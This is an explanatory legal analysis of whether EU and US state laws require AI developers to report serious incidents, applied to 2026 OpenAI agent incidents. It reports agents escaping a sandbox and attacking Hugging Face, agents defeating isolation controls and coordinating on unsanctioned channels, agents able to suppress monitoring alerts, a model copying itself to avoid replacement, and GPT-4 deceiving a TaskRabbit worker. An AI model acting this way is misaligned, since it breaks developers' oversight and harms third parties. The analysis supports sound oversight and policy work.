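A provider has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. A likely reason is that a stolen model or a disabled power grid can keep causing damage, and an early warning lets the authorities limit it. Even the shortest deadline is two days, while a nuclear operator must make most of its calls to the regulator within eight hours.

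The initial report covers when the incident happened, what harm it caused and to whom, the chain of events, and the evidence of the model's involvement. It also describes how the provider responded and any steps it recommends to the authorities. The provider may submit an incomplete report if it records what it does not yet know. It may also combine several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but the deadline for the first incident still applies.

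The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. A nuclear plant also has 60 days to file its LER, but the period starts when the event is discovered. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. If that took a year, the provider would file about 13 updates, and the complete analysis might not reach the AI Office until 14 months after the incident.

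### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

Model weights are the numerical values that software adjusts during training. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own computers, beyond the developer's control. Samwald and colleagues use the term "(self-)exfiltration" for cases in which an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the weights or transfers them out of secure storage. The term applies even if no one copies the weights or uses them to cause harm.

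The duty to report a breach of secure storage is closer to the nuclear rules than anything in the Act's own definition. Secure storage is a kind of barrier, and a nuclear plant must similarly report a seriously degraded barrier such as its reactor vessel. Staff can also check who or what opened the files against a record of who had permission.

The wording is less clear than this suggests, because the Code does not define a "serious" cybersecurity breach. It also requires the model's involvement to have "led to" the breach, which hardly describes a person using an employee's password to steal the weights. But the Code's glossary treats the items listed after "including" as the minimum that a term covers. Theft of weights is one of those items, so it presumably counts no matter who steals them.

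It is less certain that the Code can make such a breach reportable at all, because the Act's four kinds of harm do not include cybersecurity breaches. Signatories may have agreed to report one more kind of event than the Act requires, or the Code may only set a deadline for breaches that already meet the Act's definition, such as one that seriously damages property. The glossary supports the second reading because it gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation of the same term.

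The wider view fits the Code's list better. The list already sets a deadline for each of the Act's four harms, and a separate entry for cybersecurity would have little purpose if it added no new event. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to interpret every measure in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A signatory could still argue that it doesn't have to report a theft of weights. In a 2025 commentary, the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

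### Providers that have not signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. A provider that has not signed must still report deaths and the Act's other listed harms without undue delay, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it. The AI Office might use those deadlines to judge what counts as undue delay.

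The difference matters most if someone steals a non-signatory's weights and no further harm follows. Article 55(1)(c) gives that provider no clear duty to tell the AI Office. One could argue the theft is serious harm to property, but the provider still has its own copy. Other EU incident-reporting laws might apply, depending on what else the thief accessed.

Signing the Code does not fully protect a company either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of compliance. A company could therefore meet the Code's 15-day deadline and still face a claim that it should have reported sooner.

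### What providers do with near misses

Samwald and colleagues use "near miss" only for events that could have become serious incidents. Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent, and the police arrest him before he makes any. The provider does not have to file an incident report, because nobody has suffered harm, but it must take the near miss into account in its own safety work.

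Signatories must consider near misses when they list the risks that a model could pose. They must also review their safety and security framework, which sets out how they assess and limit systemic risks, if near misses are likely to show that a model's risks are not acceptable. By the time they place a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a model report that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update this report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a near miss has materially undermined its reasoning.

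The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, through an updated version of either document. The signatory decides whether the near miss was important enough to require an update. If it updates a model report, it need only finish the work within "a reasonable amount of time". Once it has confirmed a new version of either document, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The AI Office might also receive data on near misses in a report on a later serious incident, if the provider finds a pattern that connects them.

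The model report could work somewhat like a nuclear plant's safety analysis. The provider must specify in it how it intends the model to behave and under what foreseeable conditions its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Staff could then use the report to recognise such a condition even if nobody had been hurt. A nuclear operator that finds its plant in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety must call the NRC within eight hours, whereas an AI provider in the equivalent position must revise its model report.

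The same gap affects loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Every signatory must assess this risk. But if staff lost control of a model for an afternoon, the Code would require an incident report only if this led to one of the harms or breaches it lists.

Providers must also consider near misses involving similar models, including competitors' models. However, a provider may never learn of another company's near misses, because the Code creates no general duty to publish them or share them with other companies. The Code would at least require a company that held a warning like the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum to consider it in its own risk assessment.

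### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident but applies to different companies. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). High-risk systems include remote biometric identification and safety components in some regulated products.

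One event can fall under both articles. Suppose a manufacturer builds a high-risk diagnostic device on another company's frontier model, and a patient dies after a wrong result. The manufacturer would have to report the death to the national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might also have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

Under the 2026 regulation, a company that provides both the model and the high-risk system often sends its Article 73 report to the AI Office, which passes the information on to the national authority. Exceptions include systems in certain regulated products and systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

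The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 to clarify the definition of a serious incident and explain how the duty fits with other EU reporting rules. The draft does not cover model providers' duty under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Because both duties depend on the same definition, the Commission's view of what counts as serious harm would probably influence model providers anyway. Latham & Watkins, writing during the consultation, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one.

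The 2026 regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, and *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which companies would have to report under Article 73, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The postponement does not affect model providers' duty under Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025.

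## What must developers report under US state laws?

If a patient died because a doctor relied on a frontier model's wrong answer, the developer might have to report the death to the EU's AI Office but would not have to report it to California, New York or Illinois. Those states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and a single death qualifies only in narrow circumstances.

The three state laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the legal research organisation LawAI. The enacted texts bear this out. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* number the conditions differently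 but use the same words. A developer must report an event that meets any one of these conditions:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

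### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. The risk can come from the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys the model.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model (1) gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or (3) evades the control of its developer or user.

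These requirements leave out some very harmful events. If an agent carried out ten unrelated cyberattacks that cost $200 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. If a model shut down a hospital network and 60 patients died, the attack might fall outside the definition if a criminal gang had closely supervised the model.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so the loss of software or data counts. The EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether such losses count. California and New York exclude a fall in a company's share value. A cyberattack that cost a bank 300 million dollars to repair would therefore stay below the threshold, even if the bank's market value fell by 5 billion dollars.

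The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. The other source cannot be a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for many kinds of task), so a developer cannot use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, as well as harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

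*SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the bill's choice of dangers in terms of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology. For example, a search engine can lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can put that information together and guide the user through making one.

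### The conditions that require harm

None of the three states requires a developer to report the theft of model weights until it leads to an injury. The developer may never learn of an injury, because the thief can run the model on other computers. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lists the theft itself among the breaches that signatories must report.

The injury can be minor. If a thief used the stolen model to make a small explosive and burned a bystander's hand, the developer would have to report the incident once it found out. It would not have to report the thief using the model to steal $500 million if nobody was hurt.

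The whistleblower rules in California's Act contain a wider version of this condition, under which damage to property is enough. That version only helps determine which employees the rules protect and does not change what the company must report.

It is unclear whether harm from a catastrophic risk must itself reach the threshold. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent, and the agent's release in a railway station injures five people but could have killed hundreds. One could argue that a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. The developer could reply that the risk was of more than 50 casualties, which did not occur. Arnold and Llerena appear to think the harm must reach the threshold, since they cite 50 people and $1 billion as the upper end of the harm that the conditions require.

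They also object that the government and the public will already know about events that large. This objection is strong, but a report could still add information. The police might know that an attacker had released a nerve agent without knowing that a frontier model had helped to make it, and the developer's records might be the only evidence of the model's role.

None of the laws defines loss of control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a model operating in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer. If an agent running a warehouse's robots ignored a command to stop and a robot broke a worker's arm, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer would not have to report it if staff cut the power just before the robot reached the worker. The older nuclear rules, by contrast, cover some safety failures that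 had no consequences.

Both the weights condition and the loss-of-control condition refer to "bodily injury", which seems to exclude purely mental harm, whereas the EU's Code explicitly includes it. Even a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would usually fall outside the state laws, because the developer would not have lost control of the model and nobody would have stolen its weights.

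### Deception of the developer

The deception condition is the only one that does not require harm. To apply it, a developer must reach several conclusions about the same event, and people could reasonably disagree about each.

The staff must first decide whether the model used deception. If a company's programming agent deletes part of its own activity log, it may have done so to conceal something or to free disk space. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions. An agent that openly switched off its monitoring software and recorded doing so might not meet the deception condition.

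The deception must also be directed against the developer and undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model used by a bank deceived only the bank's monitoring staff, the developer's controls might not have failed. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader on this point because it covers a model that evades the control of its developer or its user.

Many known examples of deception come from tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. If the researchers designed the experiment to see whether a model would do this, the developer would not have to report the result. The committee also describes a case in which a model deceived someone other than its developer. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the website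 TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

The exception for tests is sensible because, without it, researchers might have to file a report whenever they looked for deception and found it, and developers would have a reason to look less hard. But the exception does not clearly cover deception found while testing for something else. If a company tested a model's hacking skills and the model hid its activity from the company's monitors, the test would not have been "designed to elicit this behavior".

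Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws do not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. The company could use its own earlier risk assessment, but no regulator has approved it for that purpose. The company would also have to connect a particular deception, such as a false log entry, with the possibility of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

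Arnold and Llerena, writing about an incident in July 2026, consider this the hardest part to satisfy. They point out that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, without more information. In their view, reporting is meant to produce that information, so a law should not require the company to have it beforehand. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because they can call first and retract the notification later. The state laws let a developer amend its report, but the developer must first conclude that it has something to report.

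### Who must report, and by when

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers of any size, with an exemption for academic research | Frontier developers of any size |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
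| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it substantially. Her memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a 72-hour deadline running from the developer's determination. The amended law added reasonable belief as an alternative starting point. She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's Act on 6 July, the Springfield Business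 Journal reported.

A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Computing power used for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's default threshold for a model with systemic risk is 10^25, a tenth of the state threshold. If a model caused an incident during training, before it reached the state threshold, the developer could argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model.

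Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states require frontier developers to report incidents whatever their revenue. Some other duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year. California business groups complained that a revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This objection has little force for incident reports, because a small company that trains a large enough model must file them too.

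A company whose model falls below the computing threshold has no duty to report, however dangerous the model is. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about such models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express limit, and Morrison Foerster suggests that it may reach developers outside the state. A company that sells access to a frontier model across the United States will probably be subject to all three laws from January 2027.

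The state laws also refer directly to incidents involving a developer's "frontier models", which avoids some of the EU's difficulty with the distinction between models and systems. If a bank built its customer service agent on a developer's model, an incident in the bank's system could still involve that model. The business groups had asked California to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, but the enacted text does not exclude them.

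A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California, it still has 15 days to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a company that discovers its model helped someone develop a bioweapon.

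The wording may not cover that example. The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident. An unused weapon has not yet hurt anyone, so the event would meet none of the four conditions for such an incident unless the model also deceived its developer. The company would very likely call the police anyway, but it could argue that the law did not require it to.

Each law would let a developer comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state designated the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, the federal requirements must also include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

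### Summaries of risks from internal use

A critical safety incident can involve an unreleased model, because the laws define a frontier model by the computing power used in its training. Developers may use such a model internally for months without any reportable incident. California therefore separately requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

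Developers must submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. New York and Illinois have adopted the same duty, but in both states the agency that receives the summaries must agree to any different schedule. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write and test its software, and concludes that the model could get around the company's monitoring and carry out a major cyberattack. The developer would have to summarise that assessment for the state even if the model had done nothing wrong.

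The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. The transparency reports required by the Act are due only at release, which is too late to disclose these risks as they emerge. Model reports under the EU's Code are also due only at release, so the states may learn about the risks of an unreleased model sooner.

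However, the summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports because the law requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of events. If an agent escaped its controls in early January and hurt nobody, the state might hear about it at the end of March, and only if the company had included it in an assessment. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

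As a partial safeguard, California requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But each developer writes its own framework, and the law sets no standard for how thorough the assessments must be. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, a year after its Act takes effect.

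The business groups also objected to the summaries. They considered a three-month schedule unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. The legislature kept the requirement but made the summaries confidential.

### Why California chose a narrow definition

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 adopted some of them, but it is a much lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure.

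Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm, removed independent audits, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The committee does not argue in its analysis that incidents without harm are unimportant or that reports about them would be useless.

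There are still practical arguments for requiring reports only when harm has occurred. Staff can usually establish that someone has been injured more easily than they can judge what a model might have done. The business groups made a related argument about the bill's whistleblower rules. They wanted a clear standard because researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk. They also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

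But the narrow definition fits poorly with the stated purpose of the reports. The committee wanted the state to identify potential harms and reduce them before they became catastrophes. The expert group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather as much evidence as possible. California does let members of the public submit reports, but only about the same narrowly defined incidents.

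When the nuclear industry complained in 1983 about the work of reporting unplanned reactor shutdowns, the NRC could point to a specific kind of event that plants already recorded. To require reports of harmless AI events, California's legislators would have had to decide which ones were worth reporting, and the AI industry had no agreed list.

New York and Illinois then adopted the definition of a critical safety incident that California had negotiated with opponents. Developers therefore don't have to classify the same event in three ways, but all three states miss the same events. California's annual review of definitions does not cover this one. The agencies in New York and Illinois have a broader remit and must include any recommended changes to their laws in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

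## Did the laws cover the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Two incidents involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested these definitions in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From May to July, OpenAI agents also used a German website, DseWiki, as a message board. OpenAI told European officials about both incidents. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report either one, and lawyers disagree about what EU law required.

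### What the agents did

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without any person telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

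The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI maintains that it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the attack, thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

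In the much less dramatic DseWiki incident, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with messages. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, while the press reported about 18,000 messages. Bas Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly (Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

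### Most of the conditions require harm

Of the three states' reporting laws, only California's was in force that summer, but the other two would have led to the same result. In Europe, OpenAI was subject to the AI Act and had signed the Code of Practice.

| Condition | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, for the same reason |
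| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the losses were far too small | No |
| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | No, although OpenAI lost control | No |
| California: deception of the developer | Disputed | Doubtful |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No sign of it | No |
| EU: infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents reached personal data | No published sign of it |
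| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Unlikely |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face attack met none of California's three harm-based conditions, because it caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. The attack resembled the conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of harm on a far larger scale.

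The loss-of-control condition leaves out even more incidents. The Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes killed or injured anyone, this condition didn't require OpenAI to report any of them.

### The argument over deception

The deception condition is the only one left under California's law. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack may have met some parts of that condition but doubt that it met all of them, so they conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

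They see a case for calling the agents' conduct deceptive, because the agents got around the restrictions on them and then tried to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information. On another reading, the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. The public accounts available in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI. The researchers had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, they had not planned for an attack on a real company. Similarly, the NRC's exemption for planned tests covers only results that a plant's staff definitely expect.

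Arnold and Llerena see the requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" as the biggest obstacle. They accept that a model that can hack on its own could do more damage, but they point out that most improvements in AI make models more capable and so more consequential. They think an attack that cost little and injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties.

This last step is open to question. The deception condition is the only one without a harm requirement, so the small amount of harm should not count heavily against applying it. The event should be judged by what it demonstrated about future risk. The cavity in the reactor head at Davis-Besse demonstrated a serious danger even though it had hurt nobody.

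Even if the condition applied, the state might not have learned much. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and OpenAI had already published a summary voluntarily.

### What emerged after July

METR's investigation in August strengthened the case that the agents had subverted OpenAI's controls. One of those controls was supposed to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had defeated it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. This does not prove deception, because an agent can break through a restriction without hiding it or giving anyone false information.

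OpenAI's statements also make it harder to argue that the attack revealed no added danger. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI also said the attack was evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get past technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that nobody directed. OpenAI could still reply that the increase in risk was not material, or that the risk was not one of mass casualties.

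In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges deception more directly, accusing OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). If agents did this during the Hugging Face attack, they probably met the first part of the condition. But the accusation concerns OpenAI's models in general, and no court has tested it.

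METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). An agent that fools one of these systems has deceived the developer's monitoring, which is what the law addresses, so the condition should cover it even if the agent has not lied to a person.

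Another allegation weakens the case for deception. The Attorney General contends that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If those signs were easy to see, the company's monitoring may have been poor, but the agents may not have hidden anything. The state therefore has to be careful about how it combines the two claims, because evidence that OpenAI overlooked obvious signs also makes it harder to show that the agents deceived it.

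An October disclosure by OpenAI fits the condition better than the July attack does. The Associated Press reports that the company had found that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Silencing an alert so that the developer does not notice an agent's actions is a fairly clear case of deception, and the exception for tests would not cover agents in everyday internal use. But the company found only that agents were able to do this, which leaves open whether any had done it outside a test. Even if one had, OpenAI would owe California a report only if the episode also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

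The deception condition fits DseWiki poorly. Hennis describes the wiki as a public forum, and it is hard to call messages concealed if anyone can read them. Agents that post on an outside website may still avoid the monitoring that their developer applies to its own systems. A single message in which two agents agreed to falsify their test results would be stronger evidence of deception than thousands of harmless messages.

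### Four kinds of harm in Europe

The EU's thresholds are lower than California's, and the Hugging Face attack might be reportable as serious harm to property. The agents compromised part of the company's infrastructure, and staff presumably had to investigate and repair the damage. The Act does not specify how much harm is serious, so it is unclear whether an attack with limited financial losses qualifies.

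The fundamental rights provision might apply if the agents reached personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the Act does not require the infringement to be serious. The duty to report would then depend on what Hugging Face kept on the computers the agents entered. The provision could cover an attack that reached a file of users' names but not an equally capable attack that reached only test questions.

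The attack fits the Code's entry for a serious cybersecurity breach better than it fits any of the Act's four harms, but it is uncertain whether the Code alone can make such a breach reportable.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition can produce that result. If the agents had escaped the sandbox but Hugging Face's defences had kept them out, OpenAI's containment would have failed in the same way, but the event would not have met the definition because no one would have been harmed. The Code would have treated it as a near miss for OpenAI to consider in its own risk assessment.

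The Attorney General's complaint contains a similar allegation, that groups of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An administrator can typically change settings and override restrictions that bind ordinary users, so this could be more dangerous than a break-in at another company. But if no outsider suffered harm, OpenAI might have to report it in Europe only as a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary Code. In California, OpenAI would have to report it only if it met the deception condition.

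### The report about DseWiki

OpenAI nevertheless filed a serious incident report with the European Commission about DseWiki, the less harmful of the two incidents. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing on 7 September 2026. Hennis reports that Regnier described incident reports as "not just a tick-box" and expected providers to be precise about the measures they planned. The Commission was examining the report and had not announced any enforcement steps.

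Hennis found that the incident did not clearly meet any part of the Act's definition. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and no published account pointed to an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. He considered a dormant wiki full of agents' messages far from serious harm to property. His view seems right on the known facts, though the messages might contain something missing from the public accounts. The Code's cybersecurity entry would also be hard to apply if the wiki let anyone edit its pages, since the agents would not have broken into anything.

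The Commission has not disclosed when it received the report or which article OpenAI filed it under. Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers of the most capable models, seems the most likely. Article 73 seems much less likely, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. OpenAI may also have used the serious-incident form without believing that any article required it to.

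A company can have good reasons to file a report that the law may not require. Hennis points to a statement in the Code that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company less to lose by reporting a doubtful case. He also notes that OpenAI had just said its disclosure practices needed to expand, so relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked odd.

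In the nuclear industry, one operator's unclear case can help others decide whether to report an event, because the NRC publishes examples of what it expects. OpenAI's report of the DseWiki incident does not yet help other AI developers in this way, because they do not know whether the Commission thinks OpenAI had to report it.

Hennis (2026) notes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that OpenAI had no standard at the time for reporting misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI told the Associated Press in November that it had since taken steps including creating a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

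### Does the AI Act reach a model under test?

All of this assumes that the Act applies to models during testing, which some lawyers dispute. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are put on the market or into service. If the exemption covers the evaluation in which the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI may have had no duty under Article 55 to report the attack.

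The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but it is unclear whether it covers agents that escape from a closed test and affect real systems. One could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet, because Hugging Face's computers were real and its staff had not agreed to take part. One could also argue that "testing" refers to what the researchers set out to do, so an accident during a planned closed test did not turn it into a real-world test.

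The first argument fits the purpose of the exemption better. A legislature can safely exempt a closed laboratory because what happens there does not affect people outside, and that reason no longer holds once it does. But the lawyers can fairly respond that a company needs to know before it starts a test whether the Act will apply, and it cannot know in advance whether its sandbox will fail.

The exemption would also be harder to use for one of the two models, because only one was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A model already on the market does not obviously become exempt again when its developer tests it. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a version without the usual filters, which was not available to the public. But the Act treats models and systems separately, so the underlying model could be on the market even if the system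 used in the test was not.

California's law clearly covers unreleased models, which the EU's law might not. But California's law usually requires an injury, whereas the EU's covers lesser harms.

The Commission has answered the lawyers mainly through enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission evidently thinks it can ask how developers contain their models, but this does not settle whether the Act required OpenAI to report what happened when containment failed. Even if the test was exempt, the Commission could seek the information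 because OpenAI also has models on the market.

Constantin cites a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. Euronews described the cases as the first test of the AI Act's limits. In late November, the Commission was still questioning both companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

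### What OpenAI told the authorities

According to the Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents, including the Hugging Face incident, before announcing them. The newspaper describes these briefings as voluntary. Both companies later handed over documents, but Euronews reported that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests.

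Such a briefing can quickly give officials useful information, but it differs from a report under Article 55 because the company chooses what to include, and outsiders cannot tell whether it believed it had a duty to disclose anything. It is unclear whether OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about Hugging Face, as it did about DseWiki. It would be strange if it had formally reported only the wiki incident. OpenAI may have regarded the evaluation as exempt testing but not the wiki activity, though it has not confirmed this.

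Arnold and Llerena listed other gaps in July, including how OpenAI had set up the sandbox, how much effort it took to stop the agents, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The August investigations and California's complaint have since supplied some of this information. For example, the Attorney General alleges that there were earlier signs of escape.

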